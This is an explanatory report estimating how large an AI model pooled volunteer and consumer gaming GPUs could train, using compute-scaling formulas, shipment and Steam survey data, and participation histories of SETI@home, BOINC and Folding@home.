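# How large a model could pooled volunteer and idle consumer computers train?

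## What does it mean to pool idle computers to train a model?

Training a large AI model takes more arithmetic than any single computer could do in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many processors. AI companies do this in data centres, where thousands of specialised chips sit close together, connected by very fast cables. In pooled training, many owners each contribute one or a few computers, which connect over the ordinary internet to train one model. Most of the literature calls this decentralised training.

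Scientists have used volunteers' computers for more than twenty years. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, describes the software behind most such projects and calls the practice volunteer computing. An owner installs a program that fetches a job from a project's server, works on it when the owner's settings allow, and sends back the answer. The jobs do not depend on one another. Anderson warns that the method is poorly suited to tasks that need a lot of network traffic per unit of computing. Ordinary training is such a task, because each update to a model builds on the one before it and the machines must keep exchanging results.

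There are two main ways to divide the work. Under data parallelism, each node (one participant's machine or group of machines) holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. In a data centre, the nodes merge their changes after every step. Low-communication methods merge them far less often, which makes home internet connections usable. Under pipeline parallelism, different machines hold different layers of the model and pass intermediate results to one another. No machine needs room for the whole model, but *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) notes that keeping machines from standing idle while they wait for others requires sophisticated scheduling.

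### Whose machines, and who wants them

Some of the owners are unpaid volunteers, who buy the computer and pay for its electricity and internet connection, while a typical science project, by Anderson's figures, spends about $100,000 a year on its server and staff. Other private owners want money, in cash or cryptocurrency, for the use of a gaming card. Small data centres with spare chips are a third source. Their machines have more memory and faster connections than a gaming PC and run day and night, so a record set on them is weak evidence of what gaming PCs in people's homes could do.

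Large companies also train models across distant sites, which people often confuse with pooling. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish the two by how many parties contribute computing power and how many sites it is spread across. Training is *centralised* when one party uses one site, as with xAI's Grok 3; *distributed* when one party uses several sites, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5; and *decentralised* when many parties use many sites, as with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect. They give no example of many parties with their chips in one place.

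Their definition of decentralised training also requires that no central body coordinate the run, and they concede that no project had fully managed this. Ownership is a more useful test for estimating size, because a central coordinator does not change how much computing power the owners have between them.

The people who build such pools want a counterweight to the largest AI companies. Kryś and colleagues describe the goal as collectively owned open models that can rival the leading commercial products. They add that owners could let a model learn from private data that never leaves their machines. Nobody in particular is in charge of such a pool, which attracts its builders but also gives regulators reason to watch it. Chips in a few enormous buildings are easy to find, and some laws attach duties to any training run above a set amount of computing. *How far can decentralized training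 over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that many proposals for monitoring AI work only as long as training over the internet stays far behind the leading companies. There might also be no way to shut down a network without a centre.

### From arithmetic to model size

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in tables. It processes text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word, and predicts the next token. Training compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

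Nearly all of this is multiplication of one table of numbers by another. Graphics processors, or GPUs, were developed for video games and are good at this because they do thousands of simple sums at the same time. They work best on large tables. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online training guide How To Scale Your Model, explains that doubling the sides of two square tables increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data the chip has to move only fourfold. The chip therefore spends more of its time calculating and less waiting for data.

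One operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second, written FLOP/s. Counting the FLOP in a training run is easier than one might expect:

- In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That is 2 FLOP.
- In the backward pass, the chip works out how the error depends on each parameter, which costs another 2 FLOP, and how it depends on the output of the layer before, which costs 2 more.

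The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for training compute, the rule is

**C = 6 × N × D**

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) put the estimate in this form, and developers still use it. It leaves out some of the computation a model uses to relate the words of a passage to one another. The omitted part is usually small, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts it at about 2% of the total in its main training phase. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, N counts only the parameters used for a given token.

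Gaming cards in a single cluster can train a language model from scratch. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 2 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with 24 and later 96 RTX 5090 cards. By the rule, the training took 6 × 2 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. The rental value of the computing was less than $6,900.

Under this rule, the same compute C can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters to find the best split. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this at larger scale, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model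 with 280 billion, but over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher.

Put 20N in place of D and the rule becomes C = 120N², which turns a compute budget into a model size:

**N = √(C / 120)**

For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, dividing by 120 gives 8.3 × 10²¹, and the square root of that is about 91 billion parameters. A model of that size would need about 1.8 trillion training tokens. The formula agrees with the projections by Hoffmann and colleagues, who give 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP for 67 billion parameters and 3.85 × 10²⁴ for 175 billion. For those budgets, the formula gives 69 and 179 billion parameters.

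Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original analysis were ambiguous by up to 15%, recalculated the ratio under each interpretation, and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. Other data give different ratios. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 on newer collections of text, and *Skaling* (2026) finds a ratio that falls slowly as budgets grow, to somewhere between 20 and 40 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a fixed budget, model size is inversely proportional to the square root of the ratio, so quadrupling the ratio only halves the size. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a ratio of 10 gives 129 billion parameters and a ratio of 40 gives 65 billion.

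Companies often train small models on far more data than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites LLaMA-3 8B, which was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, that took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a compute-optimal model nearly ten times its size. The compute-optimal size is therefore best treated as a common yardstick for budgets, and a real pool might well use the same budget to train a smaller model.

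### What a pool can deliver

The other half of the estimate starts from the hardware. For a single cluster, EleutherAI's *transformer math* writes the link in one line: the actual speed of all the chips together, times the length of the run, equals 6 × parameters × tokens. A pool of other people's machines needs two more terms, one for the hours when a machine is off or busy and one for the cost of training over slow connections:

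**compute reached = (number of machines × peak speed × utilisation × availability × duration) ÷ efficiency penalty**

The **number of machines** is the number of suitable privately owned computers times the participation rate, which is the share of their owners who lend them.

**Peak speed** is the FLOP/s listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. A chip has several peak speeds because it works faster on numbers with fewer digits. A careful estimate has to use the peak for the number format the training run uses.

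**Utilisation** is the share of that peak that goes into useful training work while the chip runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests 0.3 for large language models, since chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Large clusters can do worse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady running on data-centre chips, and 18% including the slow warm-up after restarts. That loss matters for volunteer computers, which their owners can switch off at any time. Home cards can do better. Schultheis and Alistarh reached 70% on one mid-range gaming card and 51 to 54% on a workstation with four better ones, though neither figure includes time spent waiting for an internet connection.

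**Availability** is the share of time that a participating machine is switched on, connected and free to work. The best early measurements come from SETI@home, a volunteer project that searched radio signals for signs of other civilisations. In *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, Anderson and Fedak studied more than 330,000 of its computers in February 2006. The software was running 81% of the time. While it ran, the computer had a network connection 83% of the time and the owner's settings allowed work 84% of the time. If those three figures are independent, availability was about 56%, close to the 60% that Anderson later gave for desktop computers. A SETI@home computer could keep working through a lost connection and report later, but a training node can do that only until the next exchange of updates is due.

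Anderson and Fedak also multiplied their factors together, in a forerunner of the equation above. The computers had a combined speed of 535 trillion FLOP/s, and 28% of it was left for SETI@home after every deduction. The largest deduction came from checking results, not from idle hours. The project could not trust anonymous machines, so it gave each job to two of them and compared the answers, which halved its capacity. A training pool that repeated its members' work to check it would also halve its capacity.

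**Duration** is the length of the run in seconds; a hundred days is about 8.6 million.

The **efficiency penalty** is how many times as much training compute a pooled run needs as a data-centre run to produce an equally good model. Pooled runs need more because copies of a model diverge when they seldom exchange updates. Epoch AI estimates the penalty at 1.5 for eight nodes and, if the trend continues, about 6 for 10,000. The second estimate is an extrapolation over three orders of magnitude, so it deserves little weight as a forecast, but there is no obvious better one.

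If 10,000 gaming PCs, each with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ran for a hundred days at a utilisation of 0.3 and an availability of 0.6, they would do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by a penalty of 6 gives the equivalent of 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP in a data centre, enough to train a compute-optimal model of about 46 billion parameters. This assumes the PCs can hold and exchange a model of that size, which is a separate problem. Compute-optimal model size grows with the square root of compute, so ten times the parameters would take a hundred times the machines, and more if the penalty rises as nodes join.

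## How much computing power do the world's consumer GPUs hold?

Nobody keeps a register of privately owned graphics cards, so every estimate starts from sales figures or surveys. Based on these, the world's gaming cards and gaming laptops have an estimated combined peak speed of around 8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a plausible range of 4 to 14 × 10²¹. The central figure equals the speed of about 8 million H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses as a unit because it was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

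### Estimates from spending and from shipments

The best-documented earlier estimate is *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. It took each year's worldwide GPU spending from consultancies' market reports and multiplied it by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought that year and by the share of that year's chips that probably still worked. It then added up the results for all the years.

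AI Impacts estimated a total of 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. It found little evidence on how long GPUs last and assumed an average of six years. For its low case, 1.40 × 10²¹, it assumed three years, which is typical of data centres. For its high case, 7.71 × 10²¹, it assumed that every GPU bought since 2010 still works. It also modelled spending and value for money differently in the two cases.

As a check, AI Impacts compared the total with the computing used to train PaLM, a large Google language model, which took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 64 days. Training PaLM would have used about 0.01% of the world's capacity. That share seems believable, but it would also have seemed believable if the total were three times larger or smaller.

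The figure includes data-centre GPUs as well as consumer cards, and the market reports behind it probably also include the graphics processors inside Apple's devices. It is based on 32-bit speed, which is not the speed that matters most for training. According to a note from December 2024, the data probably reflect peak performance.

A quicker method multiplies the number of cards shipped in a year by a typical card's speed and its lifespan in years, without using financial figures. One informal estimate uses 12 million cards a year, 20 trillion FLOP/s per card and five years, which gives 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. But manufacturers now ship about 12 million cards a quarter, so the estimate's annual figure may well be a quarterly one. Four times as many cards would raise the total to 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

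### Which speed to count

A graphics card has one speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and much higher ones for multiplying tables of shorter numbers. Nvidia's specifications for the RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card of 2022, and for the H100 show how much the choice matters:

| Arithmetic | RTX 4090 (trillion per second) | H100 (trillion per second) | RTX 4090s per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 83 | 67 | 0.8 |
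| 16-bit tables, sums kept in 32 bits | 165 | 989 | 6 |
| 8-bit tables, whole numbers | 661 | 1,979 | 3 |

The gaming card is faster than the H100 at 32-bit arithmetic, but six gaming cards are needed to match one H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic that most training runs rely on. Training software multiplies 16-bit numbers but usually keeps the running sums in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. Nvidia's gaming cards do this at half the speed they reach with 16-bit sums. The second row gives the speed for 16-bit multiplication with 32-bit sums, so it is the fairest basis for estimating training power. On gaming cards from the last three generations, this speed is twice that of purely 32-bit arithmetic.

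Advertised speeds are higher still. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half of them. The card's 16-bit training speed is about 210 trillion operations per second, a sixteenth of the advertised figure.

These are all peak speeds, so the deduction for utilisation still applies. Thin laptops may lose even more over long runs because they slow down when they get hot.

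### Which machines to count

Most of the world's graphics processors are integrated graphics rather than gaming cards. Integrated graphics are small, slow units built into a computer's main processor, and they have to borrow the computer's ordinary memory. Jon Peddie, whose market research firm tracks shipments of graphics chips, counts 72.8 million PC GPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 (*PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, 2026). Only 11.2 million graphics cards shipped in the same quarter, and the large majority of the rest were integrated graphics.

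Peddie's *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter* forecasts 3 billion GPUs of all kinds in use by 2029, with separate graphics chips in only 12% of PCs. Starting an estimate from the 3 billion would overstate the number of useful machines more than tenfold.

Phones, game consoles and Macs don't belong in the total either. Phones overheat and run on batteries, and console makers control what software runs on their machines. Macs are the best candidates of the three, since some have fast graphics and plenty of memory, but most training software is written for Nvidia's chips. Macs are also rare among gamers, with macOS running on 2% of computers in the January 2026 hardware survey from Steam (2026), the largest online shop for PC games.

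### Counting cards and laptops

Manufacturers shipped about 115 million graphics cards between January 2024 and September 2026:

- **2024:** about 35 million. TechPowerUp reports 8.7 and 9.5 million for the first two quarters, and Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) gives 8.1 million for the third. The last quarter works out at just under 9 million, because TweakTown's *NVIDIA and GeForce RTX has 94% of the discrete GPU market* reports a 36% rise over the following year, to the 11.9 million in PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026).
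- **2025:** 44.8 million, according to Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*.
- **First nine months of 2026:** 35.5 million. This adds the 11.2 million of the third quarter to 11.8 million from Peddie, in *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*, and 12.5 million from Peddie, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*.

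These numbers are less reliable than they look. PC Gamer notes that they count cards shipped, not cards sold, and doubts the quality of the data. Peddie reported that card shipments in the third quarter of 2026 fell by 4% in one release and by 9.9% in another, issued a week apart. Some of the cards go to offices, internet cafés and small data centres.

The number of cards in use depends on how long they last. At about 40 million new cards a year, an average life of three years leaves 120 million in use, and six years leaves 240 million. Peddie's forecasts of the number in use have changed a lot. The late 2024 forecast was 119 million by 2028, while the 2026 forecasts are 183 million by 2029 and 193 million by 2030. A central estimate of 180 million seems reasonable.

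The Steam survey is the best guide to average speed because it lists the share of its users who have each graphics chip. Combining its January 2026 table with the makers' specifications gives an average 16-bit speed of about 40 trillion FLOP/s for desktop cards, including old ones without special circuits for multiplying matrices. The worked example in the previous section used 100 trillion FLOP/s, which only fairly expensive cards reach.

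Laptops are harder to count because Peddie's releases include them in wider totals. The Steam table shows one chip with a laptop label for every five desktop cards. Among the three newest generations the ratio is closer to one in three, and many older laptop chips share a name with a desktop card. Gaming laptops average roughly 25 trillion FLOP/s, though each one's speed depends on how much power its maker allows the chip.

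| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards in use | 120 million | 180 million | 240 million |
| Average speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Gaming laptops in use | 24 million | 36 million | 80 million |
| Average speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| **Total (FLOP/s)** | **4.1 × 10²¹** | **8.1 × 10²¹** | **14.4 × 10²¹** |
| Equivalent in H100s, at 16 bits | 4 million | 8 million | 15 million |

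The low speeds allow for Steam's users probably owning better cards than other people, and the high speeds allow for newer cards bought since January. By November the RTX 5070, a 2025 card, was the most common model on Steam, with 3.68% of computers, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026).

At 32-bit speed, the central total would be about 4 × 10²¹, almost exactly what AI Impacts estimated. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because the AI Impacts estimate is more than three years older and includes chips that this one leaves out. Still, the two methods have few inputs in common and give totals of the same order of magnitude.

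If all these machines trained for a hundred days at a utilisation of 0.3, they would do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If only one in 10,000 took part, the total would be 2 × 10²⁴, before accounting for hours offline or slow connections. The participation rate therefore matters far more than the uncertainty about the stock, which is about a factor of two either way.

Totals this large are easy to get wrong by a factor of a thousand. A claim of uncertain origin, widely shared in June 2026, held that a quarter of US home PCs would match Anthropic's computing power, and it involved a figure of 1.25 to 2.5 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). That figure cannot support the comparison, whatever chips Anthropic has. It is too low for the PCs, because some 30,000 to 60,000 average gaming cards would reach it. A million H100s have a 16-bit speed of about 1,000 exaFLOP/s, which is 400 to 800 times the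 claimed figure.

### How much memory the cards have

A card's memory limits how much of a model it can hold and train, so a large part of the stock may be of little use for a large model. Steam publishes memory sizes too, but those figures have become unreliable. The share of computers with 16 GB of graphics memory was 14.6% in January 2026, 25.9% in July according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*, and 17.1% in November according to HardverFokusz.hu. These swings are too large to be real, since they would require gamers to buy tens of millions of cards in six months and discard them in the next four.

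The most likely explanation is faulty measurement. 3DTested's *Valve says it misreported VRAM capacity on some graphics cards* reports that Valve, the company behind Steam, cast doubt on its own January figures. Lilly (2026), in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*, suspects that the July figure includes integrated graphics that share the computer's main memory. The most common card model available with 16 GB was in only 2.4% of computers, and some cards of that model have 8 GB. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, suggests that a sampling error or a change in detection caused the November swing.

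Counting by model avoids the problem, because we can tell how much memory most cards have from their names. The table below applies this method to Steam's January list and the central estimate of the stock. The ranges are mostly due to two popular models, the RTX 4060 Ti and 5060 Ti, which Nvidia sells with either 8 or 16 GB.

| Memory | Share of Steam computers | Cards and laptops worldwide | Combined speed (FLOP/s) | Share of total speed |
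|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GB or more | 23–27% | 64–76 million | 4.5–5.0 × 10²¹ | 55–62% |
| 16 GB or more | 9–13% | 26–37 million | 2.5–3.1 × 10²¹ | 31–38% |
| 24 GB or more | 2% | 6 million | 0.8 × 10²¹ | 10% |

Cards with more memory are also faster, so a memory requirement excludes a much larger share of owners than of computing power. A project that accepted only cards with 16 GB or more would turn away at least five in six owners but keep about a third of the total speed. A 24 GB minimum would leave the equivalent of fewer than a million H100s worldwide.

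The shares have probably risen a little since January. The January list omits AMD's RX 9070 XT, a 16 GB card that has a 1.33% share in a later list given in TweakTown's *Radeon RX 9070 XT is now AMD's most popular PC gaming GPU*. The 24 GB share is the most reliable of the three, because the November survey's figure of 2.3% nearly matches the count by model.

Further growth is less certain because AI data centres have bought up much of the world's memory production. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, expects that card makers may keep memory sizes the same for longer or raise prices.

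### How the consumer stock compares with data centres

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from around the start of 2026, puts the world's data-centre AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It adds up chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using company accounts and press reports. Most of the estimates for individual chips have a 90% range spanning about a factor of two. The total does not subtract retired chips, though this matters little when most of the stock is new.

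Consumer machines held 8 million H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the combined total at that point. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed, and on that measure the consumer stock would come to about 15 million H100-equivalents, level with the data centres. But many older gaming cards can do fast 8-bit arithmetic only on whole numbers, which few training runs use, so the lower figure is closer to what a training pool could use.

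The world's consumer GPUs would also need far more electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the data-centre chips would draw just over 10 gigawatts. At a typical 180 watts each, 180 million gaming cards would draw more than 30 gigawatts and provide about half the training speed.

The consumer share is shrinking, whichever unit one uses. In recent years the data-centre stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If it kept that pace through 2026, it would now be around 45 million H100-equivalents, and the consumer share would be about 15%.

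New shipments also add more computing power to data centres than to gaming PCs. Peddie estimates that 3.75 million data-centre GPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, up 29% on the previous quarter. If each is as fast as an H100, a cautious assumption for 2026, those three months of shipments equal nearly half the computing power of all consumer GPUs. The 11.2 million gaming cards shipped in the same quarter add at most about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, and many replace older cards. Peddie expects yearly gaming card shipments to fall by a quarter between 2025 and 2028, to 33.6 million, as AI companies outbid gamers for memory.

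## How many people have lent their computers to volunteer projects?

Shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, owners were lending about one graphics card in 8,000 to Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At the project's peak in spring 2020, they were lending about one in 700. Matching the second figure would be a good result for an AI project that relied on unpaid volunteers.

### SETI@home

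SETI@home started in May 1999, and its founders hoped for 50,000 to 100,000 computers. More than 5 million people eventually registered, but Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, put the peak at about one million active participants, during roughly a year of worldwide media coverage. Numbers gradually fell once the coverage ended. The project had 350,000 active computers in 2006 and 140,000 in 2020. About 91,000 volunteers were active in March 2020, fewer than 2% of everyone who had ever registered. The team stopped sending out work at the end of that month, because further results would have added little and it still had to analyse the ones it had.

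Other projects have a similar gap between registered and active users, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of a pool's size. Rosetta@home, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has about 1.4 million registered users and 12,000 active ones. Einstein@Home, which looks for spinning neutron stars, had about 16,000 active users out of a million in December 2023.

In October 2005, computers at workplaces and schools did about a third of the work done with SETI@home's original software. Some employees had installed the software without permission, and a few lost their jobs over it.

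Even as the project shrank, its speed rose from about 100 trillion FLOP/s in 2006 to 600 trillion in 2020, because newer computers were faster and the software could use GPUs from about 2010. Among the Windows versions of the program, those for GPUs did 86% of the computing. *HEP@Home* gives the early pool's speed as 60 trillion FLOP/s for about a million computers, which is less than the peak 32-bit speed of one RTX 4090.

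SETI@home, one of the most successful volunteer projects ever, did roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its two decades of operation. That is almost exactly the compute used to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022.

### BOINC

BOINC, the software platform that Anderson's team built after SETI@home, lets volunteers choose among projects in many sciences. It has also lost most of its machines:

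| Date | Active computers | Total speed (petaFLOP/s) | Speed per computer (billion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | 528,000 | 5.4 | 10 |
| Early 2018 | 858,000 | 22.6 | 26 |
| August 2026 | 131,000 | 15.2 | 116 |

One petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a thousandth of an exaFLOP/s. The 2010 figures come from Guinness World Records' *largest computing grid*, and the 2018 figures come from *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018), which also gives 175,000 active volunteers. By August 2026, BOINC had 25,314 active volunteers. In eight years it lost about 85% of both its volunteers and its computers, but only a third of its speed.

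Even now, the average BOINC computer does less than 1% of what an average gaming card could do at its full 32-bit speed. This is because many BOINC projects have no GPU version, some often run out of jobs, and most volunteers' machines are not on all day. BOINC's website also calculates FLOP/s from the credit that projects award each day, so its figures measure work done rather than hardware owned. The speeds in the table are therefore a poor guide to what the same machines could do in training, and the counts of machines are more useful.

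Speed estimates also vary with the method. *Powershare Mechanics* (2019) gives 27 petaFLOP/s for BOINC on 2 December 2018. Anderson, writing a week later, gives 93 petaFLOP/s for volunteer computing in general, which may include Folding@home, a project with its own software. The lower figure seems more plausible for BOINC alone, since Anderson puts three of its best-known projects at about 1 petaFLOP/s each.

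Projects that need a good graphics card are even smaller. GPUGRID, which simulates molecules on Nvidia cards, had 1,754 active computers in 2026, according to its *View breakdown by BOINC version*.

### Folding@home and the pandemic

Folding@home began in October 2000. It simulates how proteins move, which helps researchers find places where a drug could attach. In September 2007 it became the first computing system to pass 1 petaFLOP/s, largely thanks to owners of Sony's PlayStation 3. A later update to the console's system software ended their participation.

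At the start of 2020, Folding@home had about 30,000 active devices. It then began studying the new coronavirus, and within three months it had more than a million devices, according to Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*. They count about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores running simulations at the peak.

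A core is one of several calculating units in a computer's main processor, the CPU, so 4.8 million cores means far fewer computers. Kryś and colleagues mistakenly cite this figure as 4.8 million CPUs. The project's own statistics, which a volunteer copied into the forum thread *F@H OS Stats* in March 2020, list 2,970,711 cores in 386,529 CPUs, or nearly eight cores per CPU. At that ratio, 4.8 million cores would be about 620,000 CPUs.

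Figures for the peak speed differ by a factor of almost five, depending on the unit and the period:

| Figure | Unit | Machines counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2.43 exaFLOP/s | x86-equivalent | Project website, 12 April 2020, over a longer period |
| 1.01 exaFLOP/s | x86-equivalent | Zimmerman and colleagues, over three days |
| 0.53 exaFLOP/s | native | The same three-day count, converted |

The units differ because a GPU can do some operations, such as a square root, in one step, where an ordinary PC (x86) processor needs several. The native figure counts such an operation as one step, while the x86-equivalent figure counts all the steps a PC processor would have taken, which roughly doubles the total for a GPU. The period matters because a count over a longer period includes more machines that have already left, and Zimmerman and colleagues note that the website used a longer period than they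 did.

The native figure assumes speeds from Zimmerman and colleagues of 1.672 trillion native FLOP/s for a GPU and 0.0127 trillion for a core. At those speeds, 280,000 GPUs provide 0.47 exaFLOP/s and 4.8 million cores provide 0.06. The GPU speed is deliberately low. Their own figure for a GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, is 5 trillion. If every GPU had been that fast, the native total would have been about 1.5 exaFLOP/s.

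GPUs supplied most of the peak speed, although CPUs outnumbered them. Kryś and colleagues calculate the GPU share at about 94%, which is correct in x86-equivalent terms. In native terms, the share is 88%.

All these speeds describe capacity, because they come from multiplying the number of devices by an assumed speed for each. Some of that capacity went unused. In March 2020, when the website showed more than 1.5 exaFLOP/s, a volunteer in the forum thread *FAH Stats* wrote that there was a shortage of jobs.

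Most of the new volunteers have since left. On 31 October 2025, Folding@home ran at 24.8 x86-equivalent petaFLOP/s (12.9 native), about 1% of its April 2020 peak and a quarter of the 98.7 petaFLOP/s that the forum thread gives for just before the surge. A fan site, LAR.SYSTEMS's *We Are Everything*, counts 9,361 active contributors in 2026.

### What share of graphics cards took part

The participation rate is the number of GPUs lent divided by the number in use. The 2018 and 2020 rates in the table below are based on an assumed 200 million separate graphics chips in use, a round number close to the 216 million gaming cards and laptops estimated for 2026. If the true number was 130 million, those rates would be about 50% higher, and if it was 300 million, they would be a third lower.

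Folding@home's speed gives an estimate of how many GPUs it had. Just before the surge, its native speed was 47,344 trillion FLOP/s. Its 327,712 CPU cores account for about 4,200 trillion of that, and the rest equals about 26,000 GPUs at 1.672 trillion each. The same calculation for the later March figures in the thread gives 261,000 GPUs, close to the 280,000 that Zimmerman and colleagues report for the peak, so the method seems sound.

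There is no core count for October 2025, but the number of GPUs can be estimated. Only GPUs create the difference between the native and x86-equivalent speeds, so that difference implies about 6,400 GPUs if the project still assumes the same speed per card.

| Project and date | GPUs lent | Share of GPUs in use | One in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, just before the surge | 26,000 | 0.013% | 7,700 |
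| Folding@home, peak, three-day count | 280,000 | 0.14% | 700 |
| Folding@home, peak, longer count | 650,000 | 0.32% | 300 |
| Folding@home, October 2025 | 6,400 | 0.003% | 34,000 |
| Volunteer computing, December 2018 | at most 560,000 | at most 0.28% | 360 |
| BOINC, August 2026 | at most 131,000 | at most 0.06% | 1,700 |

The last two rows are upper limits. Anderson counts 560,000 GPUs in volunteers' computers in 2018, but many were probably integrated graphics, and many others sat unused because their owners had chosen projects that run only on CPUs. The 2026 row assumes that every BOINC computer has one gaming card, which certainly overstates the number of cards.

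The longer count at the peak, which assumes that GPUs supplied 94% of the 2.43 exaFLOP/s, is also too high for a training pool. It includes cards that joined for one evening and left, which would have contributed little to a training run lasting months. The three-day count better measures how many cards were available at once.

If owners lent the same share of today's consumer GPUs as in those three days, the pool would have about 300,000 cards and laptops, with the peak speed of roughly 11,000 H100s. At the rate just before the surge, it would match about 1,000 H100s. These figures assume average cards and leave out the effects of hours offline and slow connections.

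Anderson was far more optimistic about how many people could be recruited. He cites studies suggesting that 5 to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part. He applies this rate to more than 2 billion consumer PCs with a combined peak of 6,000 exaFLOP/s, allows for hours offline, and estimates a potential of hundreds of exaFLOP/s. By his own count, volunteers were then supplying 0.093 exaFLOP/s. SETI@home and Folding@home both had worldwide publicity and neither came near 5% of PC owners, so low awareness probably doesn't explain the gap. It seems more likely that the studies covered people who were already interested, or counted everyone who ever tried the software.

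### How many hours a day the machines are available

Anderson and Fedak's measurements imply that computers were available 56% of the time, or about 13 hours a day. For mobile devices, which BOINC uses only when they are plugged in and fully charged, Anderson gives 40%, or about 10 hours. *Astropulse* (2012), which describes a sister project of SETI@home, roughly estimates capacity by assuming that machines are on a third of the time, or 8 hours a day, so its figure deserves less weight than the measurements.

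None of these figures is specific to graphics cards. A CPU can do background work while its owner writes emails, and BOINC runs its jobs at the lowest priority so that the owner hardly notices. But training on a graphics card would compete with a game for processing time and memory, so a gamer would probably pause it every evening.

The measurements also come from people who had chosen to take part and had not yet left, many of them enthusiasts. For committed volunteers, 50 to 60% seems a fair assumption. For casual volunteers who join during a period of heavy publicity, the figure might well be closer to a third.

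Volunteers also leave for good. Some BOINC jobs take weeks or months on a typical computer, and Anderson reports that some of these never finish because the machine disappears or its owner loses patience. BOINC therefore lets long jobs return partial results. A training project would need similar protection, since its runs last for months.

### Why people join and leave

Surveys mostly find that volunteers want to help science. In one study of more than 400 active Folding@home participants, many had friends or relatives with the diseases the project investigates. Korpela and colleagues add competition and community as motives, citing research on volunteers in several fields. SETI@home published rankings of its top contributors and let people form teams, often by country or employer. Some members recruited friends and family to improve their team's position, and others bought computers with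 several GPUs just to run SETI@home.

Folding@home's managers have said that such hardware hobbyists contribute substantially more computing power than other volunteers, and the project's points system encourages them. In *FAH Stats*, the volunteer who wrote about the job shortage expected about 353,000 points for a job on a gaming card and about 4,000 for one on a 24-core CPU. A training project might therefore gain more from a few thousand people with several good cards each than from a million casual users, and the enthusiasts' machines would also be easier to keep online.

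Less is known about why people leave. Participation in SETI@home fell after the media lost interest, even though the project had rankings, teams and volunteers who answered beginners' questions. Volunteers also pay for their own electricity, so contributing more costs them more. It is unclear whether this drives many of them away, because most surveys are of people who are still taking part.

### What the surge means for AI training

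Folding@home's surge happened under very favourable conditions. The whole world faced the same emergency, hardly anyone objected to the project's aim, and Zimmerman and colleagues note that many people felt helpless and were looking for something useful to do. Training a language model is a less obviously good cause, and some people would oppose it.

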